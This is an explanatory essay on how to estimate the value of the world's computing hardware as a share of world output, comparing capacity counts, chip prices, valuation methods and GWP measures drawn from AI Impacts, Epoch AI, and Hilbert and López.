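# The Value of the World's Computing Hardware as a Share of World Output

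## What the share of world output in computing hardware means

The world's computing hardware is every machine that calculates, including phones, laptops, servers, and the specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI systems. Its share of world output is its total value divided by gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. Grace (2016), writing for AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, estimated that the hardware was worth about $1 trillion in 2007, or 1.5% of GWP.

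People who forecast AI progress care about this share because computing power is one of the main inputs to AI, and estimates of how much exists can differ a thousandfold. Multiplying an estimate of capacity by a price turns it into a sum of money, which is easier to judge. Grace took up the question after finding that some estimates at the time implied hardware worth up to forty times all the world's wealth. AI Impacts' *Global computing capacity*, which its publishers now mark as out of date, treats any estimate under which hardware would cost more than 10% of GWP as implausibly high. That threshold is a judgement, and the page doesn't derive it, but it is still useful because the estimates it excludes tend to exceed it by a wide margin.

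Forecasters also use the share to estimate how much further spending could grow. If the world spends 1% of its output on hardware each year, a tenfold rise in spending would take 10% of output, and a hundredfold rise would take all of it. Any growth in computing power beyond that has to come from cheaper hardware or a larger world economy. According to the news summariser AskFuzz, Goldman Sachs found that investment in past general-purpose technologies usually peaked at 2% to 5% of GDP, and it expects US investment in AI to be 1.8% of GDP in 2026.

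### The formula and its units

The basic calculation has three inputs:

**Hardware share = installed capacity × price per operation ÷ GWP**

Installed capacity is the number of operations per second that all existing machines could perform at full speed. Most machines sit idle much of the time, so they actually do far less work than this. Price per operation is the purchase price, in dollars, of hardware that can perform one operation per second. The buyer can then run that hardware for years.

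Computer scientists usually measure computing speed in FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers stored in a form that can hold fractions. One GFLOPS is a billion (10^9) FLOPS and one TFLOPS is a trillion (10^12). Older sources count instructions per second (IPS), or millions of them (MIPS). An instruction may do arithmetic or only move data, and on a modern chip a single instruction can perform many calculations at once. AI Impacts treats the two units as roughly equal, which is accurate enough for an estimate that could be off by a factor of several.

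Grace used this formula to calculate the share for 2007. Hilbert and López, who compiled an inventory of information technology worldwide, found that the world's computers could perform about 2 × 10^14 million instructions per second (MIPS). Hardware cost roughly half a cent per MIPS that year, which puts its total value at $1 trillion, or 1.5% of the GWP of about $66 trillion.

A chip performs more operations per second when it uses fewer bits to store each number, so a count of operations per second depends on that number of bits, called the precision. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, performs about 2 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers and about half as many on 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, therefore reports the capacity of AI chips in H100-equivalents, or multiples of one H100's capacity.

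For one type of chip, the choice of precision does not affect the value as long as capacity and price are measured at the same precision. Halving the operations per chip doubles the price per operation, so capacity times price still equals the number of chips times the price of a chip. Errors can arise when the capacity and the price come from different sources. For example, multiplying a capacity in 8-bit operations by a price per 16-bit operation gives twice the true value. Mixing peak and typical speeds causes the same kind of error. AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023) estimated 3.98 × 10^21 FLOPS, but according to a note added in December 2024, that figure probably reflects maximum performance. Multiplying it by a price per operation achieved in practice would overstate the value.

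### A stock divided by a flow

Installed hardware is a stock, valued in dollars at a single moment, while GWP is a flow, measured in dollars per year. Dividing the stock by the flow gives a number of years, so the hardware share is a length of time. A stock worth 1% of GWP equals 3.65 days of world output. At the 2026 GWP of about $128 trillion, that is $1.28 trillion, enough to buy about 38 million H100s at the 2022 price of $34,000 that Epoch AI gives.

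The spending share is a different ratio, equal to one year's hardware purchases divided by that year's GWP. Both quantities are flows, so the ratio cannot exceed 100% for long. The hardware share has no such limit because it divides the value of a stock by a year's output. The value of other long-lived assets, such as houses, can also exceed a year's output.

In a hypothetical world that produces $100 trillion a year and spends $1 trillion of it on computers, the spending share is 1%. If each computer lasts four years and purchases have held steady, the computers in use are worth $4 trillion at the prices their owners paid, so the hardware share is 4%. If purchases have instead doubled every year, the computers in use include $1 trillion from this year and $500 billion, $250 billion and $125 billion from the three years before, so the hardware share is only 1.9%. The hardware share gets closer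 to the spending share as purchases grow faster.

Sources do not always make clear which ratio they report. AI Impacts puts hardware at around 0.3% to 1.9% of GWP at the end of 2015. The cheapest hardware then cost about $3 per GFLOPS, which AI Impacts spread over an assumed three-year life to get $1 per GFLOPS per year, and its range matches this annual price. At the full $3, the same machines would be worth roughly 0.75% to 5.6% of GWP. The same page's figure of 1.5% for 2007 uses the full price, so treating the two as a trend would compare the value of the whole stock in 2007 with one year's cost in 2015.

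Most recent figures give spending on hardware as a share of output, because companies and statistical offices record purchases but nobody counts all the machines. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, estimated that investment in computing infrastructure made up about 1.5% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from an average of 0.7% from 2015 to 2022. This is a ratio of two flows, investment and output, for one country, so it cannot be compared directly with Grace's 1.5% for the world in 2007, although the numbers are equal.

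### Four values for one machine

"Worth" is also ambiguous. It can mean historical cost, the price the buyer originally paid, which never changes. For a P100, Nvidia's flagship AI chip of 2016, that was about $5,700. Adding up historical costs gives the total amount spent on the machines now in use.

By 2022 the H100 performed seventeen times as much computation per dollar as the P100, by Epoch AI's figures, so matching one P100's computing capacity with H100 hardware cost about $335. This is the replacement cost, which is what someone would pay today for hardware that does the same work. Applied to all the world's hardware, it is the cost of rebuilding the world's computing capacity from nothing. The basic formula gives replacement cost when it uses a current price per operation. The $335 is a little theoretical, since an H100 does the work of about a hundred P100s and is only sold whole,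 but the rounding hardly matters for a large stock of machines.

Another measure is book value, the figure companies use in their accounts. Accountants start from the purchase price and write off part of it each year over the period they expect the machine to be useful. With a six-year life and equal yearly deductions, the P100's book value was $2,850 after three years and zero after six, even if it was still running. Book value measures how much hardware contributes to the assets companies report, and how large a loss they would declare if they scrapped it. Because it depends on the lifetime accountants choose, two firms with identical machines can report different values.

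Resale value is what a buyer would pay for a used machine. Owners, and lenders who have accepted machines as security, can use it to estimate how much cash the machines would bring. When new chips are scarce, a used one can sell for more than its book value. Multiplying today's second-hand price by the number of machines in the world would overstate what they could all be sold for, because the price would collapse if even a modest part of the stock came up for sale.

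Because computing prices fall so fast, the historical cost of an old fleet is much higher than the cost of matching it today, and the gap grows with the age of the machines. Replacement cost is the better measure for testing an estimate of capacity, because the capacity and the price then refer to the same date. Historical cost suits questions about how much the world has been willing to pay for computing hardware.

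### Which measure of world output

GWP is the sum of all countries' GDP, converted to a common currency. One method converts each country's output into dollars at market exchange rates. The other uses purchasing power parity (PPP), which adjusts for price differences between countries. For example, a dollar buys more haircuts and housing in India than in the United States. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes both figures. In October 2026 it forecast that world output in 2026 would be just over $128 trillion at market rates, according to Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026). Its PPP figure is about $224 trillion.

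Measuring world output at market exchange rates rather than at purchasing power parity (PPP) raises the hardware share by a factor of 1.75. A stock worth $2 trillion is 1.6% of GWP at market rates and 0.9% at PPP. Market rates fit the question better because chips trade across borders at dollar prices, and low wages in Mumbai don't make an H100 cheaper there. Dividing hardware at world prices by output at PPP would adjust the denominator for local prices but not the numerator. The case for PPP is stronger where much of the cost is local labour, as with the buildings that house the machines. China's output roughly doubles under PPP, from $21.5 trillion to $44.6 trillion, so the choice matters most for questions about what China could afford.

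Revisions to GWP matter much less. The April edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) put 2026 output at $126.3 trillion at market rates and $222.8 trillion at PPP, within about 1.5% of the October figures. Forecasts at market rates also depend on exchange rates, and the October edition assumes that most real exchange rates will stay at their average for the four weeks to August 28. Growth over several years has a larger effect. World output in current dollars was $87.2 trillion in 2018, so $1 trillion of hardware was 1.1% of GWP then and is 0.8% in 2026. The hardware's value and world output therefore need to be from the same year and in that year's dollars.

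Some authors divide by world wealth instead, as Grace did at first, using a total of $250 trillion. This compares a stock with a stock, and because computers are part of the world's wealth, a result above 100% would be impossible rather than just surprising. But wealth is harder to measure than output, and household wealth includes land and shares, whose prices have little to do with how much computing anyone can buy. World wealth in Grace's figures was also about three times GWP, so the same hardware is about a third as large as a share of wealth as it is as a share of output.

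### What counts as computing hardware

The narrowest common definition of computing hardware counts only AI chips. Epoch AI defines these as processors specialised for the massive parallel arithmetic that AI models need, such as Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. The five largest designers had shipped about 20 million of them by late 2025. Even this definition is imprecise, because a chip needs memory to work. The US Federal Reserve (2026) tracks the cost of leading chips in dollars per TFLOPS and per unit of memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data. It describes fast memory as an increasingly binding constraint as AI models grow. Two machines with equal FLOPS can therefore differ considerably in price.

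A wider definition covers all servers, including the ordinary ones that run websites and company databases. A still wider one adds personal computers and phones. There are billions of these, and households buy many of them, so records of company investment miss a large share. The definition can also extend to embedded chips, the small processors inside cars, washing machines and industrial equipment. These are very numerous and mostly cheap, and few analysts try to count them all.

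Changing which machines count as computing hardware can alter total capacity far more than total value. Hilbert and López separated general-purpose computers from application-specific ones, which include graphics chips. In 2007 the application-specific machines had 32 times the computing capacity of the general-purpose ones. At half a cent per MIPS, the world's general-purpose computers would have been worth only about $30 billion, yet one market research firm put computer hardware revenue at $193 billion in 2009 alone. A single price evidently does not fit both kinds of machine, so the $1 trillion estimate for 2007 is less reliable than its simple arithmetic makes it appear.

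Data centres also need networking equipment, buildings and a power supply. Epoch AI lists servers, the facility and networking as the three largest costs of a data centre, and Juniewicz counts all three. To isolate the part due to AI, Epoch AI takes spending on computers above its earlier trend and adds data centre construction and an estimate for networking. This narrower definition lowers the US figure for early 2026 from 1.5% of GDP to about 0.8%. A building is not computing hardware in the strict sense and may outlast several generations of the machines inside it, so it makes sense to leave it out when valuing the world's computers. But the cost of doubling the world's computing capacity would include buildings, as well as power plants where the local grid has no electricity to spare.

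Sources often don't state which equipment they count as computing hardware. Statista, a company that sells market data, put worldwide spending on computing hardware at $418 billion for 2012 and $987 billion for 2013. AI Impacts, which quotes both numbers, could not find the reason for the jump. Spending cannot plausibly have more than doubled in a year, so the 2013 figure most likely includes more kinds of equipment.

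## Counting the world's installed computing capacity

Nobody keeps a register of the world's computers, so researchers estimate installed capacity indirectly. They have counted devices and multiplied by the speed of each, worked back from chip companies' sales, and converted spending on hardware into operations per second. The resulting totals cover different machines and different kinds of operation. A capacity figure derived from spending also can't be used to check that spending, which limits its use in estimating the hardware's value.

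### Counting devices

Grace's figure for 2007 is based on a count of devices. Hilbert and López (2012), in *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute*, describe how they estimated the totals for 1986 to 2007. They covered 60 types of technology and used more than 1,100 sources, about 300 of them on computation. For each type of computer, they multiplied the number of devices by the performance of one device, then added up the results.

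The world's computers could perform 7.3 × 10^14 instructions per second in 1986, 2.25 × 10^16 in 1993, 1.8 × 10^18 in 2000 and 1.96 × 10^20 in 2007. Capacity therefore grew about 270,000-fold in 21 years, or 81% a year, while world output grew about 6% a year.

In this inventory, general-purpose computers are machines whose users decide what to run on them: personal computers, servers, mainframes, supercomputers, game consoles, phones and pocket calculators. Application-specific computers do one job inside another device. General-purpose capacity grew by 61% a year and application-specific capacity by 86%, so the general-purpose share of the total fell from 41% in 1986 to 3% in 2007.

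Hilbert and López consider their list of general-purpose machines complete, but they sampled only three kinds of application-specific chip. Digital signal processors convert between analog and digital signals in devices such as modems and CD players. Microcontrollers run appliances and parts of cars. Graphics processing units (GPUs) produce the image on a screen. Microcontrollers provided most of the world's computing capacity until the mid-1990s, when GPUs overtook them. The sample was large enough to show, as they intended, that application-specific capacity exceeded general-purpose capacity and was growing faster. It leaves out many simpler chips, so the totals are too low by an unknown amount.

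The unit of measurement is a bigger problem for pricing the total. In the second part of the article, Hilbert and López explain that they measured speed in MIPS on Dhrystone 1.1, a standard test program, mainly because most records from the 1980s and 1990s use MIPS. The score depends on a processor's design and on how quickly the machine moves data in and out, so it overstates the speed of some computers and understates that of others. The industry rates supercomputers and GPUs in FLOPS, and Hilbert and López converted those ratings into MIPS. GPUs dominated the total by 2007, so that year's figure depends heavily on the conversion, as does the $1 trillion that Grace derived from it.

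They did not adjust for better software, although faster algorithms let the same hardware do more in 2007 than in 1986. Adjusting for this would require statistics on which algorithms the world's computers run and how often, which don't exist.

All these figures describe installed capacity. For general-purpose machines, Hilbert and López also estimated the capacity in use by multiplying installed capacity by the hours that users report spending with each type of machine. This was between 6% and 9% of installed capacity throughout the two decades. Actual use is lower still, because a computer rarely runs at full speed while somebody types on it. Servers and supercomputers run for more of the day than personal computers, so personal computers made up 66% of installed general-purpose capacity in 2007 but 52% of the capacity in use.

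Installed capacity is the right quantity for valuing hardware, since a laptop costs the same whether its owner uses it for one hour a day or ten. Estimates based on the computation that machines actually perform need to be scaled up to full capacity. On these figures, skipping that step would undervalue the stock of general-purpose computers by a factor of at least 11.

### From chip sales to H100-equivalents

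The most detailed recent counts cover only AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database lists estimated sales in units and in H100-equivalents. It now includes chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon. These companies seldom publish unit sales, so Epoch AI infers many of the figures from revenue.

Nvidia reports its revenue from data centre computing products every quarter. This revenue was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Epoch AI assumes that 95% to 99% of it comes from hardware and splits it among chip models, based mostly on what Nvidia's executives tell investors. It then divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price to estimate how many chips were sold. It uses a price range of $27,000 to $35,000 in 2023 and $22,000 to $30,000 in 2025 for the H100 and the similar H200.

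The count depends heavily on the assumed price. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia earned about $126 billion from H100s and H200s up to October 2025. At $30,000 each that is 4.2 million chips, and at $25,000 it is 5 million. Epoch AI's model can be checked against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who disclosed that the company had sold 4 million H100s and H200s outside China, along with 3 million chips of the newer Blackwell generation. The model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, which are 8% above and 15% below his figures. These errors are small for a method that relies on press reports of prices.

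Google designs its TPUs and until recently was their only direct buyer. Epoch AI therefore starts from the accounts of Broadcom, which arranges their manufacture. Broadcom's revenue from AI semiconductors was $12.2 billion in its 2024 fiscal year, and its executives have said that custom processors make up 65% to 70% of such revenue. Subtracting the roughly $1 billion that Meta spent leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google. Epoch AI then adds up what each TPU costs to make and applies a profit margin of about 60%, so a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. This gives a price of $12,000 for the TPU v7, the newest model in 2025. One research firm put the price at $8,000, which would mean the same spending bought 50% more chips.

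The estimates for Amazon show how large the errors in this kind of inference can be. Epoch AI initially estimated from data-centre and analyst evidence that Amazon had received 2.5 million of its Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, and was relatively confident that the total exceeded 2 million. Amazon then disclosed a figure of 1.4 million, which Epoch AI adopted. The correction removed about 0.7 million H100-equivalents, or some 5% of the estimated world total at the time.

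For Huawei, Epoch AI combines other analysts' estimates, which differ widely. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 production at 200,000 AI chips, while SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, projected about 800,000. The department may have counted only chips made entirely within China.

To add up different chips, Epoch AI divides each model's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's and multiplies by the number sold. In Epoch AI's quarterly data, a Blackwell B200 counts as 2.5 H100s and an A100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2020, as about 0.3. The H20, a slower version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, counts as 0.15. These ratios compare theoretical peak speeds, but performance on real work often depends as much on memory and on the links between chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold in a year, while capacity for running AI agents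 grew 4.6-fold on an index that accounts for memory and communication.

Most of the 90% confidence intervals in Epoch AI's database span a factor of about two. The intervals don't account for hardware the database leaves out: gaming graphics cards, chips for self-driving cars, chips from smaller designers, and everything sold before 2022 (before 2023 for Google and before 2024 for most of the other designers).

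Epoch AI also does not subtract retired chips. The rapid growth of the stock limits the resulting overcount. If the stock triples every year, chips more than three years old make up only 4% of the total, even if all of them still work.

The delay between sale and use has a larger effect. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. About 16 million of these were running by then if chips take one quarter to install, and about 12 million if they take two. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and had cut it to weeks by the end of the year. The full delay can be longer, because Nvidia can record a sale when it ships to a server manufacturer, before the chips reach a data centre. The 20 million figure is better for valuing hardware,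 since chips have value before they are installed.

The total has risen quickly with each update. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from January 2026, gives more than 15 million H100-equivalents, but its Nvidia figures end in October 2025. Epoch AI later estimated world AI capacity on March 31, 2026 at 20.2 million. That is barely more than cumulative sales through December, as expected if chips take about three months to come into use.

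According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity sold each quarter rose roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Sales were roughly 4 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, so growth at the more recent rate would have brought cumulative sales to about 39 million by the end of September 2026. This extrapolation is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that Broadcom shipped 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. Those chips are equal to 2 million H100s, which would be 25% of the capacity sold that quarter.

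A survey of buildings offers a partial check on the sales figures. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes an inventory that by September 2026 covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI capacity. If those sites held more chips than companies had apparently sold, the sales total would be too low. Because the inventory is incomplete, finding fewer chips wouldn't show that the total is too high.

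### Converting spending into operations

Capacity can also be estimated without any count of devices. Hilbert and López describe how another group of researchers, studying company servers, added up the money spent on them and multiplied by the performance that a dollar buys. AI Impacts did the same for all the world's GPUs and TPUs in its estimate for early 2023:

**Capacity = sum over past years of (spending × FLOPS per dollar × share still working)**

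AI Impacts based its spending figures on consulting firms' estimates of the GPU market from 2017 to 2022, which it extended to other years. It calculated FLOPS per dollar from a trend that Hobbhahn and Besiroglu had fitted to a dataset of GPUs, at 32-bit precision. It assumed that a GPU lasts six years on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years, and called this part of the estimate highly speculative. The result was 3.95 × 10^21 FLOPS.

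TPUs made up less than 1% of the combined total of 3.98 × 10^21 FLOPS. Google had published a capacity of 9 × 10^18 FLOPS for one data centre, in Oklahoma. AI Impacts extrapolated from it to the seven centres that appeared to have TPUs and got 2.9 × 10^19 FLOPS. The TPU figure uses a 16-bit format, so the total mixes two precisions, but the TPU share is too small for this to matter.

The lower estimate of 1.41 × 10^21 assumes that GPUs last three years on average and that buyers got only as many FLOPS per dollar as machine-learning GPUs offer. The upper estimate of 7.77 × 10^21 assumes that every GPU sold since 2010 still exists and that buyers got as many FLOPS per dollar as the most cost-effective models offer. Even this range may be too narrow, because the consulting firms' reports are behind paywalls and AI Impacts could not fully establish how they measured the market or what they included.

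As a plausibility check, AI Impacts calculated that training PaLM, a large language model Google released in 2022, used about 0.01% of this capacity for 64 days. That share seems plausible, but so would 0.1% or 0.001%, so the check could not have detected a tenfold error.

Checking the capacity by working out what it would cost is no better, because the calculation is circular. Suppose buyers spend $50 billion on GPUs in a year when a dollar buys 20 GFLOPS. They get a trillion GFLOPS, or 10^21 FLOPS. Multiplying that capacity by the price, five cents per GFLOPS, gives the $50 billion they spent. If a dollar had really bought only 10 GFLOPS, the true capacity would be half as large and the true price twice as high, so the value would still be $50 billion. The estimate of capacity could be wrong by any factor without the value looking odd.

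When the purchases span several years, the value falls below total spending, because older machines cost less to match at today's prices. If a dollar now buys twice as many operations as it did three years ago, $50 billion of hardware bought then would cost $25 billion to replace. This valuation is legitimate, but it depends only on past spending, the share of machines still working and how fast prices have fallen, because the number of operations a dollar buys cancels out. So the rule that hardware should not cost more than 10% of GWP can't be used to detect an inflated capacity figure if the figure was derived from spending. It can only show that the spending estimate was too high.

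Taking the price from a different source doesn't solve the problem, because the calculated value then differs from the original spending by the ratio of the two prices. If capacity is calculated at five cents per GFLOPS and then valued at fifteen, the result is three times the original spending, and the difference reflects only the gap between the two sources' prices.

Much of Epoch AI's data has the same limitation. Epoch divides Nvidia's revenue by an assumed price to estimate the number of chips, so multiplying the chips by that price just gives back Nvidia's revenue. The unit counts that Nvidia and Amazon disclosed are better tests because they didn't come from an assumed price. Hilbert and López also avoided this circularity by counting devices rather than dollars. Multiplying their 2007 capacity by a price per MIPS was therefore a real test, since it could have produced an absurd answer.

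### Why the totals do not form a series

The published totals cover different machines and count different operations. The table includes a rough 2023 estimate from *Deep Thought, Deep Learning and the World's Total Computing Resources*, an article in The Chip Letter, a newsletter about the chip industry.

| Source | Date | Machines covered | Operation counted | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
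| Hilbert and López | 2007 | General-purpose computers and three kinds of embedded chip | Instructions | 2 × 10^20 |
| AI Impacts | Early 2023 | All GPUs and TPUs | Mostly 32-bit | 4 × 10^21 |
| The Chip Letter | 2023 | Top 500 supercomputers and public cloud, without that year's new H100s | 64-bit | 3 × 10^19 |
| Epoch AI | March 2026 | AI chips | 8-bit | 4 × 10^22 |

Comparing the figures for 2007 and early 2023 directly would imply that capacity grew by about 21% a year, after growing by 81% a year for two decades. Growth may have slowed somewhat, but much of the apparent slowdown probably comes from the change of unit, since the 2007 figure depends on converting GPU speeds into MIPS.

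Totals for the same date can also differ widely. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates up to March 2023 add up to about 400,000 H100-equivalents, or 8 × 10^20 8-bit operations per second. AI Impacts' total for that quarter is five times as large, even though it counts mostly 32-bit operations, which chips perform more slowly. The main reason is probably that AI Impacts' market figures appear to include the graphics chips in ordinary computers and phones, while Epoch AI counts only data centre chips sold since 2022. Both totals could be about right if most GPU capacity was still in consumer devices at the time.

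No single conversion factor can make totals of computing capacity at different numerical precisions comparable, because the ratio between speeds differs from chip to chip. The Chip Letter gives the H100's speed as 26 TFLOPS on 64-bit numbers. On 32-bit numbers it gives 756 TFLOPS, 29 times as fast, when the chip uses its tensor cores, which are circuits specialised for neural-network arithmetic. For older machines, the newsletter assumes that 32-bit arithmetic is only twice as fast as 64-bit.

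The choice of precision changes how large the AI build-out appears in FLOPS, but not what the chips are worth. Nvidia expected to ship 550,000 H100s in 2023. They would have added 14 exaFLOPS (an exaFLOPS is 10^18 FLOPS) of 64-bit capacity to a public cloud that had at most 25. Their 32-bit capacity would have been about eight times that of all the older supercomputers and cloud machines together.

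The Chip Letter's estimate includes ordinary processors, which the AI chip counts omit, but its basis is weak. It assumes 30 million cloud servers at 500 GFLOPS each, which the author calls a wild guess. The newsletter's total for the world's leading supercomputers and public cloud is about 30 exaFLOPS. A reader replied that China's industry ministry had reported 197 exaFLOPS for China alone, over six times as much. The ministry may have counted more machines, or measured their speed at a lower numerical precision.

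The newsletter also leaves out phones, home computers and companies' private servers, on the grounds that nobody could easily combine billions of personal devices to work on one problem. That is sensible for a study of usable computing power, but a valuation should include this hardware because people paid for it too. In Hilbert and López's inventory, personal computers, game consoles and phones made up about 97% of general-purpose capacity in 2007, and servers only about 3%.

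## Choosing a price per operation, and how far it moves the answer

Because the value of hardware is capacity times price, a tenfold error in the price per operation makes the hardware share wrong by the same factor. Errors that large are easy to make. In the third quarter of 2025, some buyers of AI chips paid eighteen times as much as others for the same peak computing capacity. Even for a single H100, the price per operation varies thirtyfold depending on the kind of arithmetic.

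### Which price to use

AI Impacts used $3 per GFLOPS for 2015 because graphics chips at that price were the cheapest hardware it knew of. The lowest price is the right one for testing whether an estimate of capacity is too high, because if the total cost is implausible at that price, it would be even higher at the prices people actually paid. An average price is better for valuing machines that exist, since the lowest price undervalues them.

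Epoch AI calculates such an average for AI chips by dividing the total performance of the chips sold in a quarter by what buyers spent on them. It measures performance in bit-operations per second, which is operations per second times the number of bits in each number, so a chip that runs twice as fast on numbers half as long scores the same. At the end of 2025, an average dollar bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second, while a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought 3.6 × 10^12. Pricing all AI chips as if they were TPU v6es would therefore undervalue them by a factor of 2.6. At the other extreme, Nvidia's H20 delivered about a third as much per dollar as an H100.

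However, an outside buyer could not have bought chips at the TPU price, because Epoch AI prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners. It prices Nvidia's chips at what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's profit.

That profit is large. Epoch AI added up the cost of a B200's parts and estimated that the chip costs about $6,400 to make. It assumed that a silicon wafer costs $17,000, that 40% to 70% of the dies (the pieces cut from the wafer) work, and that memory costs $14 to $17 per gigabyte. It also allowed for packages that fail after assembly, which waste the dies and memory inside them. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts the memory at $2,900 and the packaging, which joins the dies to the memory, at $1,100. The dies that do the calculating account for less than 15% of the cost.

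The price of $37,000 that Epoch AI uses for a B200 is nearly six times this production cost, though some of that money pays for server parts. For the chip alone, Epoch AI estimates a gross margin, the share of the price left after production costs, of about 80%. SemiAnalysis put the H100's margin above 85%, so buyers paid more than 6.6 times what the chip cost to make. Nvidia pays for research and software out of this margin, and it probably earns a lower margin on the larger assemblies in which it sells most of its chips.

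Valuing hardware at production cost would therefore cut the share by a factor of roughly five to seven. The buyer's price matches GWP better, because GWP counts goods at market prices, including sellers' profits. Production cost matters more for estimating how much hardware the world could build, since competition could push prices towards it.

Margins also explain most of the TPU's apparent price advantage. A B200 costs about $14,600 per H100-equivalent, and a TPU v6e about $4,400. If Nvidia sold the B200 at the 60% margin that Epoch AI assumes for Broadcom, the chip would cost $16,000, or $6,300 per H100-equivalent. That would be 1.4 times the TPU's price per H100-equivalent, down from 3.3 times.

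Pricing a whole machine instead of a bare chip makes less difference for AI hardware than for personal computers, which contain much more besides the processor. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the eight H100s in a server cost about $195,000 in 2023, or $24,000 each, while the complete server cost about $34,000 per chip. For the newer GB200 racks, which hold 72 chips, one estimate is $44,000 to $49,000 per chip, against $30,000 to $40,000 for a B200 on its own. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus 2007) notes that in late 2005 a $218 Intel processor went into an $809 Dell computer, so the machine cost 3.7 times as much as its processor.

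A whole data centre costs more than the servers in it. If servers made up two thirds of the total cost, an assumption used only for illustration, the data centre would cost 1.5 times as much as its servers and about twice as much as its bare chips.

Using launch prices can distort the answer about as much as the choice between pricing the chip and pricing the server. Epoch AI gives $34,000 as the H100's release price, but Nvidia's chief executive said the company had earned $100 billion from 4 million H100s and H200s, or $25,000 each. Both of his figures are round, and Epoch AI estimates from the accounts that the average was closer to $30,000.

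All of these are prices for peak speed. A chip that averages 40% of its peak costs 2.5 times as much per operation actually performed. Peak speed can also be a poor measure of how much better a new chip is than an old one. Nvidia quotes benchmarks from April 2026 in which a B200 generated text for about $0.02 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and an H100 for about $0.09. The H100's cost was 4.5 times the B200's, but the GB200 offers only 1.8 times as many peak bit-operations per dollar as the H100. The two tests used different software, which explains some of the difference, and the B200's larger and faster memory probably explains more. For this kind of work, replacing an H100 may cost less than half what peak speeds imply.

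The answer also depends on the date of the price. Epoch AI's quarterly figures put AI chip purchases from 2023 to 2025 at about $355 billion in 2025 dollars. At the average price per bit-operation in the last quarter of 2025, the same capacity would have cost about $245 billion, or 31% less. The gap is this small only because buyers spent more than half of the money in 2025.

### Half a cent per MIPS in 2007

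AI Impacts' $1 trillion valuation for 2007 applied half a cent per MIPS to every kind of machine, which is far too low a price for whole computers. At that price, the general-purpose computers, which performed 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second, would have been worth only $32 billion. US businesses alone spent about $95 billion on computers that year, and those machines did not lose two thirds of their value within months.

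Sales figures suggest that AI Impacts should have used a price 14 to 26 times as high. General-purpose capacity grew by 61% a year on average, so about 38% of the capacity in use at the end of 2007, or 2.4 × 10^12 MIPS, was less than a year old, ignoring replacements for scrapped machines. The revenue figures AI Impacts quotes imply that the world spent $175 billion to $320 billion on computer hardware that year. Dividing this by the new capacity gives 7 to 13 cents per MIPS.

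At 7 to 13 cents, the general-purpose computers were worth $460 billion to $840 billion, or 0.7% to 1.3% of GWP. This range depends only on the sales figures and the growth rate, so it can't confirm Hilbert and López's count.

The half-cent price comes from *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, by Luke Muehlhauser and Rieber, who extended an older dataset on computer prices with figures from websites that review and list hardware. According to AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), the data appear to cover only CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers. If the price is for a processor alone, multiplying it by 3.7, a factor based on Nordhaus's Dell, gives about 2 cents per MIPS. The choice of processor may explain part of the remaining gap, since the average machine sold was probably worse value than the best processor on the market.

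The half cent is also low compared with the trend in the same data. AI Impacts estimates that the price fell from about $5 per MIPS in 2000 to about 0.16 cents in 2014. At a constant percentage rate of decline, it would have reached 9 cents in 2007, which is within the range from the sales figures. A single year's price can be far from the trend, but an estimate that depends on that price carries all of its error.

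The other $950 billion or so of the valuation comes from the graphics and embedded chips, and that figure is probably much too high. A graphics chip performs far more operations per dollar than a CPU, so a CPU's price per operation overvalues it. Many of these chips were also inside computers and game consoles, so valuing those machines at full price already counts them. AI Impacts' price was too low for the computers and too high for the graphics chips, and the two errors partly cancelled. The total therefore looks plausible, but it is weak evidence that either the price or the capacity was right.

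### One chip, several prices per operation

An old price distorts the estimate far more when it is applied to new capacity. Suppose the world's AI chips can perform 3 × 10^22 operations per second. That is the peak speed of 15 million H100s on 8-bit numbers, and it is close to Epoch AI's count for late 2025. At the 2015 price of $3 per GFLOPS, these chips would be worth $90 trillion, or 70% of GWP in 2026. At the H100's release price of $34,000 per chip, they would be worth about $0.5 trillion, or 0.4%.

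The second price is 175 times lower than the first, mostly because the two use different kinds of arithmetic. Nvidia lists H100 speeds from 67 TFLOPS on 32-bit numbers to 3,958 TFLOPS on 8-bit numbers. The highest figures assume sparsity, which can double the speed when enough of the numbers in a neural network are zero and follow a set pattern (Nvidia 2022). Those speeds are half as high without sparsity, according to the Nvidia datasheet, so the 8-bit peak is then 1,979 TFLOPS. Epoch AI uses this lower figure to count H100-equivalents.

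| Arithmetic on an H100 | Peak speed (TFLOPS) | Price per GFLOPS at $34,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, ordinary circuits | 67 | $0.51 |
| 32-bit, tensor cores | 495 | $0.069 |
| 16-bit, tensor cores | 990 | $0.034 |
| 8-bit, tensor cores | 1,979 | $0.017 |
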